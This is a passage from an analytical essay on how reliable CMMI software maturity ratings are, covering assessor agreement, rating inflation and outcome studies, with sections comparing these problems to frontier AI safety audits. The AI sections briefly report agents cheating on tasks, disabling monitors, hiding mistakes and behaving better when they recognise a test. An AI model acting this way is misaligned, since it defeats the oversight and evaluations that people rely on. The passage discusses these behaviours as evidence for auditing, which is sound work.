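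That figure is a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha:

α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions ÷ variance of the total score)

where N is the number of questions. Alpha is near 1 when the answers rise and fall together from company to company, and 0 when they are unrelated. Fusaro and colleagues projected the quoted 0.9, which covered 65 questions, to all 85 and got 0.92, just above the minimum of 0.9 usually recommended for important decisions. They then analysed answers from 79 experienced software maintainers who had rated their own departments, and again found high consistency.

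This is respectable evidence that the questions belonged together, but not that a second evaluator would have given the same level. Coaching could even raise alpha, because a company whose staff have learned to say yes to everything gives perfectly consistent answers. El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, compare this kind of problem to a fuel gauge whose readings are repeatable but always ten litres too high.

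Buyers used the level despite the instructions to evaluators. Bollinger and McGowan made the stronger argument about the questionnaire, which the SEI was already replacing. By 2009 they viewed its successor, CMMI, more favorably, describing it as a collection of reasonable practices that were necessary but not sufficient for the most important software.

### Would another assessor agree?

The SPICE project ran trials to find out how often assessors agree. The usual design put two assessors in the same interviews with the same documents. They rated each process separately, and only then compared notes and settled on a joint rating. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

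κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two careless assessors who each mark 90% of practices "fully" achieved and the rest "largely" achieved will agree 82% of the time by chance.

*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, reports a 1996 study of a British aircraft manufacturer. One assessor from inside the company and one from outside rated each of 15 processes in a department whose software tested aircraft electronics on the ground. The pair reached the researchers' minimum level of agreement, a kappa reliably above 0.4, on 9 processes, including 4 on which they agreed perfectly, and fell short of it on the other 6.

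The 6 failures had different causes. On one process the assessors gave the same rating 94% of the time, but nearly all their ratings were identical, which left too little variation for kappa to be informative. On three others, one assessor was consistently harsher. In one of these, quality assurance, the insider gave higher marks, as one might expect of an employee, partly because of information that the interviewees had not mentioned. In another, maintenance, the insider was a senior manager who rated the company much lower than the outsider did, and the two agreed no better than chance. On the remaining two processes neither assessor was consistently harsher, but they disagreed so often that the rating depended heavily on who gave it.

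Agreement was better at the French drug company Sanofi, where Simon and colleagues had two outside assessors rate 40 examples of processes from two departments. Kappa, in a version that counts small disagreements less than large ones, ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the five attributes and was 0.70 for the resulting level. One assessor had 14 years in the industry and the other only 3, so they were not obviously similar. But the study used only these two assessors, and they did not rate levels 4 and 5.

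*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) combined four such studies, with 70 process ratings from 19 projects in 7 European organisations. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the values below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78. El Emam had dropped one further rating as an outlier because an assessor was extremely biased. That is reasonable when setting a benchmark for ordinary assessments, but a buyer worried about inflation would want to see that kind of case.

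This kind of assessment is therefore far better than guessing, but not precise enough to support a fine distinction between two bidders. A CMMI team of four or more people should do better than one person working alone. But the trials tested only how assessors rated shared evidence. Two teams that chose their own interviews would have had more to disagree about, and none of these studies compared two complete appraisals of the same company.

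Using fewer grades doesn't reliably solve the problem. Merging the four marks into two at the aircraft company clearly improved agreement on five processes, but at Sanofi the four-point scale mostly did as well as or better than the shorter ones.

The errors that remain probably favour the company, whereas random disagreement would raise some companies' ratings and lower others. At Sanofi, the people who had been interviewed could "negotiate" the results at the final meeting by presenting more evidence. This is fair, since an assessor may have missed something, but hardly anyone will present evidence that would lower their own rating.

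### Trivial statistics at level 5

People are most likely to disagree about criteria that are hard to understand, and the hardest in CMMI are those for high maturity, levels 4 and 5. Someone who knows statistics will see statistical management as a demanding requirement, but a company with a spreadsheet full of charts can easily believe it complies.

The SEI evidently thought some companies were getting high ratings too easily. Hayes explained in 2007 that the lead appraiser now had to confirm that a substantial part of the statistical work served the company's business goals and its customers' needs. The official method's stated reason was "to prevent the granting of high maturity ratings for trivial improvements". The appraiser also had to name each activity under statistical management, the area of practice it belonged to and the goal it served.

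Many appraisers struggled to fill in the form. Some left out the activities or the goals, some supplied only a list of measurements, and some sent a lot of unrelated material. Hayes reminded them that level 4 was not about analysing large amounts of data and that level 5 was not about isolated improvement projects. The responses show that some appraisers could not, or did not, say what a company had done to earn level 5, though they don't prove that any particular company's level 5 was undeserved.

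The SEI also began to qualify lead appraisers separately for high maturity work. Hayes (2006), in *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals*, reported the first results of the written application, which came before an oral examination. Of 121 applicants, the SEI had reviewed 84. It passed 66 and failed 18. Thirteen of the 18 appealed and 9 succeeded, so 75 of the 84, or 89%, eventually passed this stage.

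Four people independently scored the same 10 applications, the SEI used their differences to tighten the scoring rules, and at least two people then scored every application. But the SEI also sent rejected applicants more detailed questions tied to the scoring criteria. Some of the 9 may have had the right experience and described it badly the first time, while others may have learned what the examiners wanted to read. The application asked mostly about experience and training, so passing it did not show that an appraiser could recognise a bad statistical model.

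The misunderstandings persist. The July 2025 edition of the CMMI Institute's audit policy lists typical errors in high maturity appraisals, including accepting goals that nobody can measure and treating simple tables or ratios as "process performance models". Such a model should use something managers can control, such as the hours spent on code review, to predict a range of likely results, such as the number of faults left in the code. A table of last year's faults does not qualify because it makes no prediction by itself.

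Another error on the list is using specification limits in place of control limits. Suppose a team usually needs 10 days to repair a fault, with a standard deviation of 1 day. Control limits come from the team's own record and are normally three standard deviations either side of the average, here 7 and 13 days. A specification limit comes from the customer, who might accept anything up to 20 days. If repairs start taking 16 days, a control chart will show that something has changed. A company that watches only the customer's limit will miss the change, but can still show the appraiser a chart.

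The policy gives no indication of how common these errors are. The 2025 revision changed only the branding, so the list may reflect what auditors saw some years earlier. Still, nearly every error on the list makes a high level easier to get.

### Where the middle levels went

Ratings were much more varied twenty years ago. The table compares the CMMI Institute's figures for 2025 with two earlier sets from the Software Engineering Institute: the *Process Maturity Profile* (2005), which covers the period to the end of 2004, and an update published six months later.

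| Level | End of 2004 (567 organisations) | Mid-2005 (782 organisations) | 2025 (5,120 appraisals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.5% | |
| 2 | 34.4% | 34.1% | |
| 3 | 26.8% | 29.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 4.0% | |
| 5 | 20.5% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 4 together | 43.6% | 41.6% | 1% |
| Level not given | 9.2% | 9.6% | |

Information theory offers a way to measure the change. The average information in a rating, in bits, is

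H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of ratings at each level. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Five equally common levels would carry 2.32 bits. The 2004 ratings carried about 1.97 bits, leaving out the organisations whose level was not given. For 2025, with the three rare levels counted as one group, the result is

0.75 × 0.415 + 0.24 × 2.059 + 0.01 × 6.644 ≈ 0.87 bits

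A five-level scale now gives a buyer less information than one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer would. However, this calculation measures how varied the ratings are, not whether they are accurate. If a steward assigned levels at random, the ratings could reach the maximum of 2.32 bits and buyers would learn nothing from them. The calculation also covers only companies that have a rating, and a buyer may still learn something from the fact that a supplier has one.

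Level 4 was already rare in 2004, perhaps because a company that has built the statistics for level 4 has done much of the work for level 5. The main change is at level 2, which used to be the most common level and now accounts for at most 1% of ratings.

This could have several innocent causes. The steward calls levels 3 and 5 the "most widely chosen", and companies prepare for the level they have chosen. The readiness review then gives them a chance to postpone. A school that entered pupils for an exam only when their teachers expected them to pass would also have excellent results. Companies that fall short may abandon the appraisal or never register the result. The two sets of figures are also not directly comparable, because the SEI counted each organisation once, by its latest appraisal, and relied on voluntary reports.

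At the end of 2004, 72% of units with 25 or fewer employees were at level 2 and only 7% were at level 3. Small units now dominate the market, so if they had kept to that pattern, level 2 would have become more common. The change in unit size therefore does not help explain the shift toward level 3. Small units may have improved, helped by better tools and more experienced consultants, or level 3 may have become easier to get.

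Since 2007 lead appraisers have had to register an appraisal before it starts. If the registration also recorded the target level, the steward could count how many companies aimed at level 3, how many withdrew and how many received a lower level. A high withdrawal rate would support the innocent explanation. It would be much more worrying if almost every company that started received its target level.

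### Thresholds that AI developers write themselves

Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks have a problem similar to the one with high maturity ratings. A framework typically describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Words like "substantial" are as open to argument as "statistical management". The developer also has more control over the result than a software contractor had. It writes the threshold, runs many of the tests, interprets the results and can revise the framework later, whereas a contractor could not rewrite CMMI.

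A software company wants to be rated above the threshold, while an AI developer usually saves time and money if its model is below it. Even so, in May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule this out. But METR later had doubts about whether Anthropic's models were still below an early-warning threshold, which shows how much the judgment can depend on who interprets the evidence.

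In 2006 the SEI required appraisers to name the activities that earned a level 5, and a similar rule would help here. A developer could state before testing which results would count as crossing a threshold, and an outside evaluator could decide whether they had occurred. But tests become less informative over time, as Anthropic's most concrete ones have, so a numerical threshold written for last year's tests may be useless this year.

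Outside groups have graded the companies instead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index with letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but none of the seven companies got more than a D for "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping far more capable AI under control. Averaging several subjects into an overall grade lets good work in one make up for bad work in another. Under the CMMI rule, each company's overall grade would have been its lowest subject grade, which might reflect catastrophic risk more accurately but would have made the companies look nearly identical. Publishing the grades for each subject, as the index does, is better than relying on either rule.

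### Grades and written findings

In written findings, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an evaluator can call a conclusion sound but the argument for it weak, which a letter or number cannot show. But written findings are long, developers can quote them selectively, and two evaluators may describe the same fault so differently that nobody can compare their findings. Journalists and investors will also invent a grade if the evaluator doesn't supply one. A fixed format would help. For each claim it examined, the evaluator would state its confidence in the claim, the evidence for it and the most important thing it could not check. Evaluators could also attach one of the proposed AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence the findings deserve.

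A coarse grade is most useful to someone who has many candidates and little time, and who can recover from a mistake. The buyer in New York with twenty unfamiliar suppliers was in roughly this position, and she could use the level to make a shortlist before looking more closely. Hardly anyone is in this position with frontier AI, where a mistake might be impossible to correct. There are only about five leading laboratories, so a regulator or a large customer can read a full report on each.

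The grade also encourages companies to work only on reaching the threshold when a large reward depends on it. Under the ISO/IEC 15504 rule, a company that wants level 3 gains nothing by raising its staffing from "largely" to "fully" adequate, however much its customers would benefit. A company far below the threshold also gains nothing from a modest improvement. Giving credit for each step would reduce this distortion, but it would also give companies more judgements to dispute.

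Regulators need a threshold because they must either allow a model's release or stop it. Even if auditors only report what they found and regulators set the threshold, auditors can still skew their findings. Gujarat divided the work this way, and its auditors reported a cluster of readings just below the legal limit.

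## Whether the rating predicts the quality of the work

A customer who insists on a level 5 supplier expects better software, delivered closer to the promised date. Even an accurate rating of the supplier's practices would be useless to her if those practices made no difference to the product. Researchers began looking for a difference in the 1990s. The most careful of them found one, but their data came from very few companies.

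### One company over many years

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, examined 30 software products from one large IT company. Products built at a higher CMM level had fewer defects. The additional process work took effort, but it left less faulty work to redo, so these products took less time and effort overall.

An earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), gives more detail on what appear to be the same products. One division built them between 1984 and 1996, writing 3.5 million lines of code for a materials planning system. A 1% increase in quality was associated with 0.45% less time per product and 0.61% less development effort. Support departments, such as quality assurance and computer operations, gained even more. But each process improvement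 raised quality by less than the one before.

Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, summarise this line of work in one number: a 1% rise in process maturity went with a 1.589% rise in quality. In other words,

quality is proportional to (level)^1.589

The formula treats level 2 as twice as much maturity as level 1, though nothing in the definition of the levels justifies that. Taken literally, it implies that moving from level 1 to level 2 would triple quality (2^1.589 ≈ 3.0) and moving from level 2 to level 3 would nearly double it again (1.5^1.589 ≈ 1.9).

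Reducing the number of defects may not help much if the worst ones remain. Hewlett-Packard set out to cut both its total defects and its serious defects tenfold. After nine years, it had cut the rate of all defects by a factor of 6, but the rate of serious ones by a factor of only 2.5. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) describes this case and examines whether CMM also reduces serious defects less than defects overall.

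Harter and colleagues had unusually good records from a contractor that built an inventory system of 7.7 million lines for one customer over 20 years and rose from level 1 to level 5 while doing so. The records covered 6,190 defects that testers found before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 that users found afterwards. Harter and colleagues called a defect severe if it crashed the system or stopped a function from working properly. They estimated that, for an average project, one more level lowered the probability that a defect was severe by about 3 percentage points for defects found before acceptance and 14 points for those found afterwards.

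The averages hide a large difference between projects. These are the model's estimates for defects found before acceptance:

| Kind of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

A higher level also made little difference to small projects, or to projects whose customer had not made its requirements clear. This is plausible, because design reviews and careful change control help most when many people have to fit their work together, and no process can reveal what a vague customer wants. The finding matters for today's buyers because most appraised units have no more than 50 employees, and many of them presumably work on small projects.

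The study has several strengths. The customer checked the defect records, the severity grades and the size of the software, and teams from outside the site did all the appraisals. Because the data follow one company, differences between companies in hiring or management cannot explain the result. The passage of time could explain it, since a team that works on one system for 20 years should improve anyway. But the contractor fell from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, and Harter and colleagues report that over the whole period the share of severe defects was higher when the level was lower. This is some evidence that the level matters apart from time, but it is weak because it rests on one bad year.

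The main limitation is that this evidence comes from one company, perhaps the same one as before. All three papers describe a long project at the systems integration division of a large IT company, so they may cover many of the same products. Together they are closer to one good case study than to three separate confirmations.

The ratings in the severity study were also probably more reliable than most, because the customer's own staff and independent auditors helped judge the contractor's processes. The study therefore shows what a mature process can do for a large project, but not what a buyer should expect from a rating that a supplier arranged and paid for itself.

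Reports from other companies support the same conclusion but deserve less weight. Agrawal and Chari cite an account by Diaz and Sligo of a Motorola unit that had 890 defects per million lines of code (converted to a common measure) at level 2 and about 126 at level 5, a sevenfold improvement. But a company whose improvement programme had failed would be unlikely to have submitted an account of it to a journal. Other studies that Agrawal and Chari review had less impressive results. One found only a weak link between maturity and the number of defects, and another found no significant link between process improvement and development cost.

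### Thirty-seven projects at level 5

Agrawal and Chari collected their own data on 37 projects from four level 5 outsourcing companies. Of these projects, 34 were ordinary business applications. For each project they knew the effort, the time, and the number of defects that customers found in the first three months of use. They also had data on about ten other factors that might matter, including the team's skill, the product's complexity, and pressure from management to finish early.

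Only the size of the software had a significant effect. A 1% larger project took 0.61% more effort and 0.27% more time, and had 0.3% more defects. A project ten times as large would need about four times the effort (10^0.61) and have twice the defects (10^0.3). Agrawal and Chari conclude that highly mature processes greatly reduce the influence of everything except size, which makes projects more predictable.

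They may be right, but their data cannot show it, because they had no projects from companies at lower levels. Skill and complexity might matter just as little at level 2. With only 37 projects, a real effect could also be too small to detect. Some factors hardly varied, including the quality of the requirements. These were good in most of the projects and changed only seven times on average after the parties had agreed on them, so the data cannot show what happens at level 5 when requirements are bad.

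The choice of projects is another problem. One company supplied more than half of them, and the companies chose which projects to submit, having been told to pick ones whose size was easy to report. The companies also supplied all the figures. Agrawal and Chari acknowledge that this could make the work look better than it was, though they think the companies' tools and reviews limited the bias.

Agrawal and Chari tested their models on projects they had set aside, and report typical errors of about 12% for effort and time but 49% for defects. The defect result may be the most useful one for a buyer, because it means that even someone who knew that a supplier was at level 5, and exactly how large the software was, could only roughly guess how many defects it would have.

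### Eighty-nine applications

Koch reports that Reasoning, a company that inspected software automatically, surveyed 89 applications and found on average no difference in the number of defects between companies that said they had a CMM level and companies that did not. Level 5 companies had higher defect rates than anyone else.

Reasoning then sent the code back to the developers for repair and inspected it again. Only the code from the CMM companies had improved. This is an important point in favour of the ratings. A company with a working process should have a way to record a reported fault, assign someone to fix it and check the result, and these companies apparently did. A buyer who expects to find faults and send them back might reasonably prefer such a supplier, even if its first delivery is no better.

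The survey has serious limits. The companies reported their own levels, and some companies lie about them. Koch doesn't say how many of the 89 applications came from level 5 companies, or whether Reasoning allowed for differences in size and difficulty. An automated inspection also finds coding mistakes, such as misuse of memory, but misses cleanly coded programs that do the wrong thing. Much of a process model is meant to prevent that second kind of failure.

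Jay Douglass, the SEI's director of business development, told Koch that a higher level significantly reduced a buyer's risk, but that a level 5 organisation could still produce "software that might be garbage". Rick Harris, who ran application development at OnStar, General Motors' in-car communications subsidiary, had some suppliers that lived up to their ratings and one level 5 supplier that did not. A manager at that supplier did not know how to write a software test plan, so Harris's staff had to train him. They also discovered that the supplier had fallen far behind schedule without telling Harris.

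### Following a process that does not fit

The US Defense Department had the same experience on a larger scale. Its Tri-Service Assessment Initiative made more than 50 assessments of major defence programmes in about four years, and in 2004 its analysts published results from the 23 that were consistent enough to combine. The assessors gave their findings only to each programme's manager, which made it less tempting for programmes to make their work look better than it was.

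About nine in ten of the programmes had processes that were inadequate for the work. Most also had trouble with testing (83%), managing requirements (87%) and rework caused by poor quality (70%). Yet no programme lacked the basic processes altogether, and most of the organisations had a formal improvement effort under way. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the department, likewise found that companies' performance did not match the ratings they claimed.

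The analysts explained this by distinguishing process adherence from process capability. Adherence means that a team sets up and carries out the processes its organisation requires, while capability means that those processes are effective for the particular programme. (The word has a different meaning in CMMI's capability levels.) One team was managing more than 20,000 software requirements by hand, following a procedure that was sound in theory but that the programme had outgrown. Another programme had set up more than 60 teams to bring its specialists together, as good practice recommended. Many people sat on six or more of them, and most of the teams could only recommend decisions.

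Checking whether programmes follow their own processes is not enough. About 12 of the 23 programmes had failed to do so properly. Of the 11 or so that had no important problem of this kind, about 9 still had processes that did not suit the job, and an appraiser who checked only adherence could have wrongly approved them.

CMMI tells companies to adapt their standard process to each project, but the analysts found that many contractors used it unchanged. Every programme they saw also had more than one developer. Several companies, each at level 3, might track software versions in different ways, and on one programme nobody could be certain which version was in use where. None of the companies' separate ratings would have revealed this.

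In the 23 programmes, a rating often failed to prevent serious trouble, even when combined with a real effort to follow the process. This doesn't show that ratings are worthless, because the analysts did not compare programmes by their contractors' levels. Level 3 companies may still have done better than level 1 companies would have. Experts who look for problems in a large weapons programme will also nearly always find some.

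### Why the evidence is mixed

Part of the disagreement comes from selection. Companies that open their records to researchers, or publish their own success stories, are probably better than average, so the favourable evidence looks stronger than it is. Selection can also make the ratings look less predictive than they are. If customers give their largest and hardest systems to level 5 suppliers, those suppliers may deliver more defects than a small firm writing simple programs, even though the small firm would have done far worse on the same job.

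Inflation is another explanation, and simple arithmetic shows how far it can go. Suppose that unrated companies leave 20 defects in every 10,000 lines of code, that real level 5 companies leave 10, and that companies with a false level 5 are no better than unrated ones. If a share s of the level 5 ratings is false, the average for all companies claiming level 5 is

10 × (1 − s) + 20 × s = 10 + 10s

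If half the ratings are false, the average is 15 and the advantage is halved. If all of them are false, the average is 20 and the advantage is gone, but the average can never exceed 20. Inflation alone could therefore explain why Reasoning found no advantage for rated companies, but not why level 5 companies did worst. Either the companies with false ratings were worse than the unrated ones, or the level 5 companies had harder work, or the result was chance. The repair results also make it unlikely that most ratings in the sample were false, since companies with false ratings should have been no better at fixing faults.

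A rating that was accurate when the appraiser signed it can also become false within a few years. The contractor in the severity study lost a level and regained it within two years. The defence analysts saw contractors start a programme at level 3 and fall to level 2 or 1 by the middle or end, usually under pressure of time or money. Most of the experts Koch consulted thought that a rating more than two years old was probably out of date. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing the defects of recently appraised companies with those of companies appraised long ago.

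The last explanation is that the ratings don't measure what the buyer wants. A company that works towards level 5 improves whatever it has chosen to measure, which may not be its defect rate. In CMMI Institute's own data, only 28% of the improvement goals that appraised companies set between 2020 and 2025 concerned quality. The rest concerned productivity, schedules, costs and other matters. A company could therefore meet most of its goals and still deliver as many defects as before.

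This last explanation, together with the difference between large and small projects, accounts for more of the evidence than inflation does. It fits the defence programmes, where people followed processes that did not suit the work, and it does not require anyone to have cheated. But none of the studies measured inflation, so we can only guess how much it contributed.

### California's court system

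In 2011 the State of California had one contractor appraise a supplier's process while another inspected the supplier's software.

The project was a single case management system for all of California's trial courts. Deloitte Consulting had been building it since 2007, and by 2011 it had about 6 million lines of code. Serious faults emerged around the end of 2009, shortly before the courts were due to test the system, and Deloitte spent about a year fixing them. The legislature then required independent reviews before the first courts could start using the system. The Judicial Council of California's *CCMS Independent Third Party Quality Assurance Reports* (2011) presents the results.

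Integrated System Diagnostics (ISD) appraised the process. According to its report, the project had worked from the start with processes based on CMMI and on Deloitte's own methods. The introduction even says that the appraisal "will result in an independent ML3 rating", meaning maturity level 3, though this may only have meant a verdict on whether the project deserved one. Four outside appraisers spent five days on site in August 2011 and judged 336 practices in 17 areas:

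| Judgement | Practices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 255 | 76% |
| Largely implemented | 27 | 8% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 16% |
| Not implemented | 0 | 0% |

The project did not reach level 3. Three failings recurred in many areas: managers did not use their measurements to decide when to step in, nobody had audited the processes for several years, and the project had no routine way to learn from its mistakes. In ISD's opinion, fixing these would have satisfied 12 of the 17 areas, still too few for level 3.

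K3 Solutions reviewed 154 of the software's more than 5,000 requirements, along with samples of the design documents and code. It ran 82 test scripts, which all passed, and watched the courts' testers run another 22, of which 19 passed. It also checked the results of a further 2,112, of which all but 4 passed. K3 rated the risk from process quality as medium and the risk from software quality as low, and it expected the system to perform as designed.

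The two reviews seem to contradict each other because they looked at different periods. ISD examined how the project had worked since 2007. It found that Deloitte had not regularly held formal reviews at the end of each phase early on, so problems carried over into later phases and became more expensive to fix, which contributed to the lost year. K3 examined the code after that year of repairs. ISD also found that almost constant supervision was now keeping the project on track, but it used a great deal of staff time. A weak process can evidently produce acceptable software if the customer is alarmed enough to supervise it closely and someone pays for the extra work.

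K3's evidence was also weaker than the pass rates suggest. The scripts tested what their writers had thought of, and K3 found it unclear whether they covered every branch of the requirements. For example, the testers had to add scripts for criminal protective orders after acceptance testing had begun. Even 82 passes out of 82 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%. Use in real courts would have been a better test, but that never happened because the Judicial Council stopped the statewide rollout in March 2012.

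The Judicial Council's letter to the legislature gave a more favourable impression than the appraisal did. All three of the "significant findings" it listed were favourable and came from K3. It said that Deloitte's work was largely but not entirely in line with level 3, and the one-page summary mentioned only "gaps". ISD's statement that the project had not achieved level 3 is on the second-to-last page of its 42-page report. The appraisal's sponsor, the director of the courts' own programme office, had chosen to examine a supplier but also had a project to defend.

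Even so, an appraisal that a customer ordered ended below its target. One case cannot show that customers get stricter appraisals than suppliers do, but it does show what a level leaves out. The list of failings showed the court what had gone wrong and what to watch during maintenance, while a rating of "not level 3" would not have shown whether the software worked.

### The steward's 92 percent

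CMMI Institute reports much more favourable results. It said in 2026 that organisations using CMMI reach 92% of their performance goals. The figure covers 83,379 goals from 24,246 appraisals over six years, far more data than any of the academic studies had.

The institute's figure combines the 88% of goals that the organisations had achieved with another 4% that they would "soon" achieve. The institute describes the results as independently verified, but the appraised organisations reported the goals and the results themselves, and they pay the appraisal teams that did the checking.

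The organisations also choose their goals. They reported about 3.4 goals per appraisal, so a company that measures 20 things can list the few that went well. It can also set goals it is sure to reach. Among organisations with a goal for complying with contracts, the median improvement was zero. Some of them may already have been complying perfectly and only wanted to continue. That is a sensible goal, but meeting it isn't evidence that CMMI improved anything.

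Chance can also produce improvement. A company's projects might average 10 defects each over the long run, with the yearly average varying randomly between 6 and 14. If managers set a goal of reducing defects after a year at 14, the next year's average will probably be closer to 10 anyway, and the company can report a fall of nearly 30% without having changed how it works.

The institute excluded 1.8% of the reported data as unusable, and it left out the top tenth of improvements so that a few extreme claims would not raise the averages. With these exclusions, defect density fell by 22% on average, though the same page gives the average as approximately 28% without explaining the difference. A fall of 22% would be valuable if CMMI had caused it.

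The figures cannot show that CMMI caused the reported progress, because they include no organisations without it. Software companies in general had better tools in 2025 than in 2020, and many would have reported progress too. The institute also does not compare the defects of level 3 companies with those of level 5 companies, which a buyer choosing between them would want to know. The 92% is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none. A better test would use customers' records. An independent researcher could draw contracts at random, count the serious defects that customers found in the first year, and compare suppliers at different levels on work of similar size and difficulty.

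### Outcome data for AI audits

Nobody has yet shown that frontier AI developers with good audits behave more safely than those with bad ones, which is unsurprising because the first embedded assessments began only in the second half of 2026. Developers and their assessors could start collecting the evidence now. If they don't, it may remain as thin as it is in software, where the best study still relies on one company that happened to keep good records, forty years after the first process ratings.

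The incidents OpenAI has published provide at most a baseline for testing its embedded assessments, because they occurred before the assessments began. By mid-October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases are valuable because they happened in the course of the company's work, not in an examination.

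Counting such cases could also reward the wrong company. OpenAI decides what to publish. A developer that watches its agents closely will also find more misbehaviour than one that hardly looks. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 60% of them, while another has 300 and detects 10%. The first would report 60 and the second 30, so the safer company would look twice as dangerous. The counts also mean little without the number of tasks the agents carried out, since nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might be remarkably few in a billion.

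The security company Gray Swan avoids some of these problems by giving every model the same tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. In early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

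Differences this large could show clearly whether an auditor's predictions were right. A single grade for a whole company would mislead, since one of the two Google models cheated about eight times as often as the other. But these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. The rates also don't show whether the company would notice cheating in its own systems or act on it. They would be most useful as one outcome among several, alongside records from real use that someone other than the developer had checked. In the severity study, the customer and the contractor each reviewed the defects that the other had reported, and an AI developer could agree to something similar with its largest customers.

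An auditor could make its work testable by writing down forecasts in advance. It might give the probability that a developer's monitoring will miss a planted attempt at sabotage, or that an agent will get around a restriction on its internet access within six months. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that there are five developers and that one of them has a serious incident. An auditor who gave all five a 20% chance would score 0.16. One who gave the right developer 80% and the others 5% would score 0.01. The score therefore rewards an auditor for telling developers apart, which a uniformly reassuring audit does not do.

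Five developers are too few to prove much, since an auditor who was right about them might have guessed. But each developer has many models, training runs and monitoring systems, and an auditor could make forecasts about all of them. Harter and colleagues learned a lot from one company this way, by comparing its products with one another over time. The forecasts would also test whether a developer's safety procedures suit the danger, not just whether its staff follow them. The defence analysts had to draw this distinction after years of appraisals that mainly checked compliance.

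Catastrophes matter most, but they are too rare to show in time whether audit ratings predict safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with bad safety practices has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a developer with good ones has a 0.1% chance. If all five developers were bad, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% (0.99^50). If all five were good, it would be about 95% (0.999^50). Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 61% sure that the developers were good. By then the developers would have replaced their models many times. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but the audits are meant to prevent one.

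Auditors therefore have to rely on smaller failures, such as an agent switching off a monitor or hiding a mistake, which are a good guide to large failures only if both have the same causes. At Hewlett-Packard, the overall defect rate fell by about 83% but serious defects fell by only 60%, so anyone who looked only at the total would have overestimated how much safer the software had become. An AI developer could likewise eliminate most of its minor incidents and leave the chance of a disaster almost unchanged.

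## What is published and how long a rating stays valid

In 2004, a customer had almost no way to check a supplier's level 5 rating. There was no public register of CMM ratings. Appraisers had to file a record of every assessment with the SEI, but Koch found that the SEI would neither say which companies it had records for nor confirm a company's claim. It also did not disclose information about appraisers it had disciplined.

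The supplier could show or withhold its findings report. The report had no required format, and one appraiser told Koch that companies pressed her to reduce the details to shallow slide presentations, which she called "fluffernutters". Buyers rarely asked even for these. V. Srinivisan, who ran the Indian supplier ICICI Infotech, said that fewer than 10% of customers wanted proof of its level 5 rating.

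Suppliers took advantage of this. A quick search found four companies (Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar) advertising "enterprise CMM 5", although Jay Douglass of the SEI assured Koch that nobody would claim a level for a whole organisation. None of the four explained where the assessments had taken place or how many projects they covered. Other suppliers had no rating at all. Ron Radice, a former SEI official, had worked with a Chicago company that in 2003 believed an offshore supplier's claim to be at level 4, though nobody had ever assessed the supplier. Douglass was sure that some companies claimed level 5 without having submitted anything to the SEI, but nobody was checking, so the number is unknown.

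### The disclosure statement and the register

CMMI introduced an Appraisal Disclosure Statement, in which the lead appraiser describes what the appraisal covered. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that, with the first version, it was often still unclear which unit of a large corporation had earned the rating. From November 2006 the statement had to list specific projects and units, explain the sampling and give the percentage of projects sampled. The SEI also had to review and accept an appraisal before the company could announce the result or use it in a bid. Contractors that wanted the Defense Department to consider a recent appraisal had to post the statement on the SEI's public register.

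A buyer could now look up a rating and see what it applied to, which answered the main complaints of 2004. But publication is still optional for most companies. Under the CMMI Institute policy that took effect in January 2026, the firm that carried out an appraisal can also ask the institute to take the entry down indefinitely. If the firm later has the entry restored, it cannot ask for removal again.

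CMMI Institute says in a notice on the register that the register includes most rated appraisals, but not all. It also says that it cannot support any claim that does not appear there. A buyer who finds no entry therefore can't tell whether the supplier lied, let its rating lapse or chose to keep it private.

Companies have a reason to publish because only those that do may use the institute's appraisal mark, a badge showing the level, a reference number and an expiry date. According to CMMI Institute, a company that posts its results online must link the mark to the register and stop using the mark when the rating expires.

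Buyers can also ask for more than the register contains. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) advises them to require that every bid include the appraisal number and mark, the disclosure statement, the final findings and a report on the company's performance. It also recommends checking that the rated division is the one that will do the work. A buyer can reject a bidder that refuses. This is probably the best protection available, but it works only if buyers ask, and Srinivisan's customers seldom did.

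### Two entries compared

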